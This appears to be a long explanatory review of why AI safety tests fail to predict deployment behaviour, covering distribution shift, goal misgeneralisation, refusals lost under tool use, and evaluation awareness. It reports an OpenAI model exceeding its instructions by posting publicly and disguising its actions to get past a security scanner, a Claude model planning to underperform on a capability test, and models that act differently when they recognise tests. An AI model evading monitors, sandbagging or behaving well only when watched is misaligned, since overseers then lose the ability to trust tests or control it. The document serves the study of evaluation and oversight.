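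The paper measures the value of this hindsight by taking the harm rate of the model a developer would choose using the training data and subtracting the harm rate of the model that turns out best on the test data. The main experiment uses the responses of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. When the researchers split the requests at random, so that the same categories appeared in both training and test data, the difference was between 0.3 and 3 percentage points, depending on how many models were available. When the test requests came from categories missing from the training data, the difference was between 4.5 and 11.3 points.

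With all 44 models available, at least one always had a clean record on the hidden categories, but the one a developer would have chosen did harm on an average of 11.3% of the requests. Part of that difference is luck, since the best of 44 records will tend to overstate how safe that model is. But random splits allow the same kind of luck, and the difference with them was only about 3 percentage points.

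The router's results also depended on the split. With random splits, it did less harm on average than the best single model chosen in hindsight, but with hidden categories it did 3.6 to 8.2 points more harm than that model. It still did slightly better on average in that setting than the model a developer would have chosen, mostly because it had settled on a different single model. The signal it used to predict harm was also weaker with hidden categories. Given one harmful and one harmless case, it ranked the harmful one as riskier about 65% of the time, compared with about 86% under random splits and 50% for guessing.

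When Bhatti and Vaddina withheld whole groups of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an AI agent reads, the value of hindsight rose from 0.3–0.4 points to 2.7–2.8. The effect was less consistent elsewhere. Only three of seven collections of safety tests met the criterion the researchers had set in advance, and their planned test on a large routing benchmark failed.

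The size of the main result also depends on how the researchers scored harm. They counted a response as harmful if either of two AI judges did. With one of the judges alone, the result falls from 11.3 points to 1.2. When the choice was between only two models, hiding categories raised the figure from 0.2 points to 2.9 under one judge and 4.3 under the other. That result is more trustworthy, although much of the effect came from requests about copyright. These results are good evidence that random splits can understate the effect of unfamiliar requests, but they don't give developers a correction factor for other systems.

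### Estimating failures too rare to appear

Even if deployment resembles the tests, developers may need to estimate failure rates too low to measure by counting failures. Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests this takes. The tester samples from a source that produces many failures, then gives each one a smaller weight to correct for the oversampling.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* why single responses can be misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

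To avoid drawing so many samples, they altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled from that, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained altered versions of a model to estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. For events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, a very small, old model, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. They chose events such as the appearance of particular words because they could check the true probabilities independently.

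Both methods estimate how a model will respond to a given prompt, and small changes to the prompt can greatly change the estimate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about 1 in a million to 19%.

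An estimate across many prompts therefore depends on how the tester chose them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers to randomly constructed prompts. When they built the prompts with a different language model, the estimates changed substantially. They describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models and warn against treating them as rates in deployment.

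Another approach is to extrapolate from the test queries that came closest to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that each query will produce the harmful behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so. They then measure how the highest values of p grow with the number of queries. In many cases, each tenfold increase in queries divides −log p for the highest p by about the same factor.

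Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. This tenfold step in rarity divides the exponent by 1.5, from −6 to −4. Two more such steps bring it to about −1.8, so the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will produce the behaviour at least 1.7% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert the probabilities to a scale on which this relationship is a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values, and extend it.

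Researchers tested a method for forecasting rare harmful responses on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because checking every possible wording of a harmful response would take too much computation.

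The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even when they do, it can fail if the riskiest kind of query is too rare to appear in the tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, its ten highest scores came from milder attacks and provided little information about the optimised ones.

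The researchers also found the problem in messages from real users. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Extrapolation is even less reliable when the test and deployment mixes differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, the worst cases from two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even when the distributions are almost identical by standard measures. Those measures give little weight to rare inputs, which may include the worst case. When they took the test prompts for the password game only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They reduced the error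 by a factor of nearly 60 by fine-tuning the model so that its worst failures followed the line, but this required samples of the deployment prompts.

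## Why systems with the same test results behave differently in new conditions

Two systems can behave identically in every test scenario and still follow different rules. Suppose a video game character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin, which is at the right end in every test level. A system that heads for the coin and a system that runs to the right will both finish every test level. If someone moves the coin to a ledge halfway along, the first system will stop there and the second will run past.

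A tester can't find out which system they have by running more levels of the original kind. Each success is equally likely under both rules, so even 100,000 successes leave the odds between them unchanged. By the rule of three, that clean record does limit the failure rate on levels of that kind to 0.003%, and the limit is correct for both systems. But the tester would learn more about how the system behaves elsewhere from a single level with the coin on the ledge.

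Reweighting the results can correct for a changed mix of inputs, but it can't distinguish the two systems, because they do the same thing in every tested level. The tester is uncertain about which rule the system follows, much as Alice's robot was uncertain about what its designer wanted it to do about lava. If several rules also fit the training data, which one the system learns depends on something else, such as the design of its network or the random numbers it started from.

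### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a game called CoinRun for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched exactly what the researchers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still dodged obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

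The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that its training did not reward. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the system no longer does anything sensible. They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes.

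"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" formally defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which the agent earns a low reward in the new conditions and its path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a set of fixed reactions. To judge the path, the paper compares the path's probability under a range of possible goals with its probability under a range of policies that react only to what is directly ahead. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that led to where the goal had been in training, and a 7% probability for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so in the video game CoinRun, researchers diagnose the failure by watching what the agent does.

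"Run to the right" is only the most plausible description of what the agent learned. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. Two parts of one system had therefore learned different rules from the same levels, and neither rule was to reach the coin. Coins still had some effect on the agent, because it missed them less often than a policy that couldn't see them would have.

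In another game, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, which the agent could not learn from training because the goal was always a yellow line. In a third game, they rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

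More varied training can prevent the problem if it varies the right thing. The 100,000 CoinRun levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always in the same place relative to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect it anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner, the agents kept relying on its location until it could appear across quite a large region.

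*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the right goal after further training on levels with the coin elsewhere, even without reward information on those levels. All of these remedies require someone to know what will change in deployment or to have access to the new conditions. The experiments also used small networks trained on one game at a time. They show that goal misgeneralisation can happen even with a correct reward, but they did not measure how often it happens in large language models.

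### Fifty models with one score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied the same problem in systems that make predictions from images, text and medical records. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many systems that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. This causes trouble when those systems behave differently on other data, because the process doesn't select for the ones that would do well there.

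Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 in the same way except for the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, altered versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
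|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The 50 copies' scores were more than 20 times as spread out on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart on the pixelated images. A slightly higher score on ordinary images did not reliably predict a higher score on altered ones. Two copies typically disagreed on about 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

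Most of the fall in accuracy, however, was common to all 50 copies. Pixelation lowered their accuracy by 56 points on average, much more than the copies differed from each other. Varying the random seed probably reveals only some of the rules that fit the training data, and D'Amour and colleagues describe their search as conservative. A larger classifier with more varied training did much better, averaging 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images, but its 30 copies still differed more on the altered images than on the ordinary ones.

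If every copy fails in the same way, the cause may be a conflict between the test and the task. D'Amour and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious ones. The ink helped with diagnosis in the training images, so any system that didn't use it would have scored worse on the test. When a process is underspecified, by contrast, a system that would do well in deployment can score as highly as the others, and the developers get it only by luck.

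The researchers found similar differences in medical systems. They trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, the same task Gulshan and colleagues had evaluated. They then tested the copies on images from a type of camera not used in training. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test, by more than the smaller sample could plausibly explain. Two of the copies gave almost equally accurate probabilities for images from the four familiar camera types, but their accuracy differed markedly for images from the new one.

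The evidence from a system for classifying skin conditions is weaker. Its ten copies seemed to vary more on one skin type than chance would explain (p = 0.03). But the researchers tested four skin types, and with four tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. They call these results exploratory.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that systems across many machine learning benchmarks still rely on features that merely happen to accompany the right answer, and that a high average can hide unacceptably poor results for some groups.

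### When test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

There is also strong evidence that ordinary test results help predict how well a model will perform in new conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on data from one source, then measured their accuracy on held-out data from that source and on data from another. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

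R² measures how well the line fits, and is 1 when every point is on it. It was 0.996 for ImageNet and a later reproduction of it. For satellite images, it was 0.984 when the shifted test used images from later years and scored each model on its worst region. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

The lines are straightest on the probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, an accuracy of 50% is 0, 84.1% is 1 and 97.7% is 2. A line through zero with a slope of 0.7 would predict that a model with 84.1% on the original test gets 75.8% in the new conditions, which is 0.7 on the probit scale. A model with 97.7% would get 91.9%, which is 1.4.

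Miller and colleagues use a simple model to show how such a line can arise. The model has two classes, each a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift brings the centres of the clouds closer together, widens the clouds, and moves the centres in a random direction. The random movement hardly affects a classifier's accuracy, because with so many dimensions its direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses to separate the classes. The other two changes multiply every classifier's probit score by the same factor, α/γ, where α is the factor by which the shift multiplies the distance between the centres and γ is the factor by which it multiplies the width of the clouds.

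The theory also predicts three ways the line could break down. Someone who knows the classifiers could choose a direction that harms some of them much more than others, extra training data from elsewhere could prepare some models for the shift, or the clouds could change shape. To test the last of these, the researchers added noise to images. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

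For some real shifts, the original test predicted accuracy in the new conditions poorly. Models that checked images of tissue samples for tumours with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training data has both wrong labels and irrelevant features, models that do better on the original test can do worse than other models in new conditions.

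These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Across models of very different quality, test scores and scores in new conditions can fall almost perfectly on a line, even if that line doesn't help to rank models whose scores differ by a tenth of a point. Developers choosing between several candidates that have all passed are usually comparing models with similar scores.

To predict a model's accuracy in new conditions from its test score, a developer also needs to know the linear trend that relates the two across models. One model's test score can't show this trend, so someone has to measure how other models perform in the new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) makes this easier by showing that how often pairs of models agree also follows a linear trend, which researchers can measure without knowing the right answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting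 performance under a shift and found that they failed on groups of images where an irrelevant attribute was strongly associated with the right answer in the training data, which is where models are most likely to have learned the wrong rule. The methods did much better on groups without such an association.

### Refusing in chat and refusing with tools

Miller and colleagues measured how well models recognise things, which doesn't establish that safety behaviour follows a similar line. For language models, the closest evidence comes from comparing how often a model refuses harmful requests in conversation with how often it refuses them when it has tools, such as database search or messaging. A model that has learned not to help with harm can give the same answers in chat as one that has learned to apologise when asked about harm. The two behave differently when they can do harm without writing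 anything objectionable.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in several settings. In one, the models had tools but were told to answer in words. In another, they were told to carry out the request with a tool. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

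| Model | Chat | Tools available, answer in words | Told to use a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |

Every model refused less often when it had tools available, and even less often when told to use one. Encouraging tool use without providing any tools had little effect. The researchers used another language model to score chat responses but scored tool use by checking which functions the model called, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

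Refusal rates in chat were also a poor predictor of which models would refuse most often with tools. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is about 0.24, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means no relationship. Seven of the eight models refused between 89% and 100% of requests in chat, and such a narrow range would weaken the correlation even if there were a stronger relationship across a wider range. But a developer choosing among models that have passed a refusal test faces the same narrow range.

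When tools were available, the models' internal activations still showed clearly whether a request was harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools raise the level of harmfulness at which a model refuses. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) also compared matched chat and tool inputs, and found that the activations associated with refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly in the tool format. The two findings are compatible if a model represents harm and the decision to refuse separately. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse in text alone and tested whether this carried over to declining tool calls. The extent varied by model.

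A model's overall refusal rates in chat and with tools don't show whether it refuses the same requests in both. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore took only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, and measured how often the model made an unsafe tool call when given a matching request with tools. The five open models tested made unsafe calls for between 10% and 52% of these requests. The requests concerned finance, healthcare, education and law, and the researchers checked the calls against 20 predefined forbidden actions.

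Command R 7B had the best result, using a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of harmless requests, so it seems to have avoided harm partly by avoiding tools. Some of the difference between the chat and tool settings may come from wording, since only the tool versions named the tools to use. Adding safety reminders to the instructions reduced the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

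More capable models can also refuse a request in words and still make the forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found this in all six models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It happened 219 times in the roughly one-third of the 17,420 runs where the model was instructed to check that actions were authorised. Five of the seven harmful scenarios deliberately tried to get round the model's safeguards, so the count is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers judged the text by the model's final message, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched private data and only then declined to share it. That would still matter where fetching the data is itself forbidden.

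### Comparisons where safety did carry over

Test results carry over to new conditions much better for some combinations of models and tools than for others. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first on their own and then inside five harnesses for scientific work. A harness is the instructions and software that connect a model to its tools and manage its steps. They made each request three times and counted it as drawing a harmful response if at least one of the three responses was harmful. For requests made directly, the table shows how many percentage points each harness added to the share that drew a harmful response.

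| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response to 2% of the requests when tested alone, but to 72% inside DrugAgent. No harness changed GPT-6-Luna's share by more than two percentage points, or one request out of 50, and STELLA didn't change any model's share by more than that. A developer who had tested the models only by themselves would have learned very little about GPT-5.2's safety inside DrugAgent, but could have predicted GPT-6-Luna's behaviour in all five harnesses.

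Judging by these figures, newer models seem to carry their refusals over more reliably, though four models are too few to establish a trend. A low figure can also mean that the harness failed to produce a useful answer, and GPT-5.5 judged all the responses, including its own. The good result for GPT-6-Luna applies only to direct requests. The researchers also tried three ways of getting round its refusals. With two of them, it gave harmful responses more often inside every harness than alone. With the third, it gave them more often in some harnesses and less often in others. The researchers don't yet know which parts of a harness cause these changes.

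One possible cause is that the harness gives the model no clear way to refuse. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks in a basic agent set-up. When the researchers added a separate step for reasoning about safety and made refusal one of the available actions, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks and still completed most harmless ones. The original refusal rate of zero was therefore largely a result of the set-up, and a chat test of either model would have done little to predict it.

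The original request may also have less influence on a model as tool results accumulate. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) used three safety benchmarks to test models that process both images and text, and found that they more often failed to refuse when they used tools. Showing the models the original request and image again just before the final answer partly restored their refusals.

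### Other languages and longer conversations

Rodríguez and colleagues cite research by Wang and others which found that the activation patterns associated with refusal carry over from one language to another. This finding gives a developer who has tested refusal in English some evidence about other languages, but it doesn't show that a model refuses equally often in each, and Kaur cites translation as one form of attack. To measure how much refusal carries over, the developer would need to test matched requests in each language.

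Models may also behave differently in conversations with many turns. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which people or programs trying to get harmful help over several turns succeeded where single requests had failed. That shows what a determined user can achieve, but ordinary long conversations may be quite different. Even without hostile users, length can matter if a model loses track of its instructions, and OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks.

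### OpenAI's long-running model

A short test may not distinguish a model that respects its limits from one that gives up easily, because both stop when they meet an obstacle. Given more time and persistence, a model may keep looking for a way around the obstacle, as happened in the case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

OpenAI built a model to work by itself for very long periods, and a limited group inside the company used it under monitoring. OpenAI says its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed the problems that followed. It doesn't name those evaluations, but it warns that tests intended for models that work on shorter tasks may miss such problems.

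The model escaped its sandbox while working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the model followed the contest's instructions and submitted its results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several later records built on its method. Earlier models had given up, so their behaviour had not shown what a more persistent model would do.

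In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation server. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what the scanner was looking for. It said openly, in its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone reading these would have noticed the problem, but a control that checked each action separately could miss it, because each one could look acceptable.

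While internal access was suspended, OpenAI changed both the model and the system around it. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, which helped the model follow them. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can now inspect long sessions more easily.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in a few internal settings where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, if the command hadn't timed out. Other people might have rated that as more severe. OpenAI then restored limited access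 and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

OpenAI says that as the model improved on the evaluations built from these incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use. If so, the test results carried over to deployment, which is plausible because the tests came from failures in similar work. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and the monitor and closer supervision, introduced in the same period, may account for part of it.

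## Systems that can tell a test from real use

A system can behave differently during a test without understanding that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) describes an experiment with evolving computer programs in which the researchers wanted to avoid programs that copied themselves quickly. They checked copying rates in certain episodes, and the programs evolved to copy slowly in those and quickly in the rest. Some Volkswagen diesel cars did much the same because people had programmed them to detect emissions tests and temporarily cut emissions.

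In both cases, the system's behaviour could depend on whether it was being tested. Mathematically this is still distribution shift, since the tests contain signs of testing and deployment does not. But a tester who notices that the coin is always at the right end of the level can move the coin, whereas signs of testing come from the testing itself, so a tester who writes a new scenario is likely to include them again. Harder scenarios, even 10,000 of them, would then show only how the system handles harder problems when it sees those signs.

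### Guardrails around a lava bridge

Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses simulated agents to illustrate the problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The agents cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava and a bridge. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in deployment they are present only half the time, and the lava is just as deadly. One agent avoids lava with or without guardrails. Another also tries to save steps, so it takes the safe path where it sees plenty of guardrails and a shortcut through the lava elsewhere. Each agent made 100,000 runs in each setting.

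| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava where it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent did slightly better in the tests, by one failure in 100,000, but in deployment it failed almost every time the guardrails were missing.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem generalises the example. It makes three assumptions:

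1. The tester sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The system's behaviour may depend on a signal that is correlated with testing.
3. There are two possible systems that behave identically in all the tested interactions and differently in some others.

No test confined to those interactions can distinguish the two systems. The probability of any test record is the probability of the tester's inputs multiplied by the probability of the system's responses, averaged over the signals that occur in testing. Both systems give the same responses to those signals with the same probabilities, so every record is equally likely from either system, and any rule for judging the records will pass both equally often.

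The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion. The proof would also work for the agent that seeks the coin and the agent that runs to the right, though neither responds to signs of testing. The second assumption makes the third easier to believe, because a single sign present in every test is enough to make two systems behave differently everywhere else. This holds whether a system uses the sign to pursue another aim or has merely learned to depend on it and fails without it.

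The theorem also does not address how likely each system is, and passing a test is still evidence against the systems that would have failed it. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and accepts that tests can find faults and limit how often a system misbehaves in the conditions they cover.

A second result limits how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. Suppose the two are equally likely, and let I be the amount of information, measured with natural logarithms, that all the system's observations together give about which one it is in. The probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). If the observations give no information about which one it is in, I is zero and the system must behave the same way in both.

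A system that guesses correctly 57% of the time has an I of about 0.01, so the limit is about 14 percentage points. It would reach that limit by misbehaving whenever it guessed that it was in deployment. This would happen 57% of the time in deployment and 43% of the time in tests, which any tester would notice. If instead 1% of situations in deployment contain something that never occurs in a test, the system gets only about a third as much information on average, but it could misbehave in exactly those situations without ever failing a test. A low average rate of recognition therefore doesn't make a pass trustworthy.

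To show that a language model can follow such a rule, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to output one harmless label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model made no errors on new requests, but when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it gave the deployment label in one of 2,880 runs and no valid label in two-thirds of them. It had learned to respond to particular phrases rather than to recognise tests in general. Because Santos-Grueiro trained this behaviour deliberately, the experiment doesn't indicate how often ordinary training produces it.

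### If the system plans for the test

Kovařík and colleagues ask how much a pass shows when a system may choose its behaviour with the test in mind. In their simplified example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses if it never writes insecure code in them. The assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to write insecure code once deployed. How much a pass shows depends on what a misaligned assistant would do.

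| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Insecure programs if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, always | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from use, chooses its best rate | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Is certain of deployment in 1% of uses | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Can always tell | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The first row shows the usual reasoning about a clean test record, which makes a pass look very convincing. This reasoning depends on the assistant's failure rate being fixed, as it would be if the insecure code came from carelessness.

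In the second row, the assistant picks a probability p of writing insecure code and has to use the same p in testing and after release. It gains nothing unless the company releases it, so it picks the p that maximises its chance of passing multiplied by the expected number of insecure programs after release, (1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p. That p is 1/1,001. If the company ran 10,000 tests, p would fall to 1/10,001 and the expected number of insecure programs after release would fall from about ten to about one, but the assistant would still pass 37% of the time. More tests would limit the harm, but a pass would be no stronger evidence of alignment.

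This depends on the assistant placing no value on secure work. If writing a secure program were worth even a thousandth as much to it as writing an insecure one, its best p would be zero. It would pass every test and do no harm as long as it couldn't tell tests from real use.

The third row covers a rare, unmistakable sign of deployment. An assistant that can expect such signs in deployment does best to write secure code until it sees one, so no number of tests without the sign will catch it. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the reverse can also happen. If tests are often recognizable as tests and deployment is rarely recognizable as deployment, a situation with no sign of either is probably deployment, and a misaligned assistant will misbehave there. A tester can then catch it with tests that have no such sign, and running more of them will help.

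All four rows depend on the company recognising any insecure code it sees. If a misaligned assistant could do harm that looked like secure work or an honest mistake, testing would not limit that harm.

Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations, and the even odds of misalignment are an assumption. They also respond to several objections. Some people would wait for more evidence that AI systems behave strategically, but such behaviour might go undetected, and remedies may take time to develop. Others expect that developers will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from reality, or that tools for reading a model's internal workings will reveal deception. These are predictions about methods that don't exist yet, and a capable system might adapt to these tools as well as to ordinary tests. Still others object that testing will fail for very advanced systems whatever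 anyone does, so improving it creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues consider that question open.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

How much this matters for current models depends on whether a model recognises a test, whether it says so, and whether it behaves differently as a result. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a record in which all three occur. Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics and gave the right answers. These answers don't show what the model would have done if it had thought the situation was real.

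Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs inside six open models that they recognize when they are being tested. They wrote 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then computed the average difference in the model's activations between the two kinds of prompt, and used it to distinguish real users' messages from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. Given one of each, this measure scored the MASK question as more test-like over 70% of the time at the best layer of every model.

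The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, found no sign of this in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to MASK questions. The internal measure also did not predict which questions would lead a model to mention it. The rank correlation between the two was below 0.19 in every case.

The models may have been recognising tests silently, but the internal measure may also partly reflect style or topic, because real users' messages differ from benchmark questions in many ways. In four of the six models, a randomly chosen direction in the activations correlated with what the models said at least as well as the internal measure did. There is still some connection, since pushing a model's activations towards the "evaluator" side made it talk about tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. That experiment didn't establish whether the models also behaved more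 safely. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of recognition was measured.

Developers usually report how often models say they are being tested, because this is easy to count. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says so significantly more often than earlier models. It also reports that Mythos 5 recognizes tests and reasons about being graded at significant rates, and that the model doesn't always put either into words.

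High rates of test recognition have already made some results unusable. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison, explains why it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a financial crime. The model often wrote that it was in a test. Because the suite consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests where it didn't write this. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for a similar reason.

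### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that mentions being tested and behaves well may be behaving well for other reasons. To check, researchers have to change only whether the model recognizes the test, and such experiments have given mixed results. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and others found that inserting or removing reasoning about being under test changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and others found that similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Editing the written reasoning may miss recognition that the model never writes down, so some researchers change the model's internal activations instead. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem in which doing this changed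 how models responded to harmful requests.

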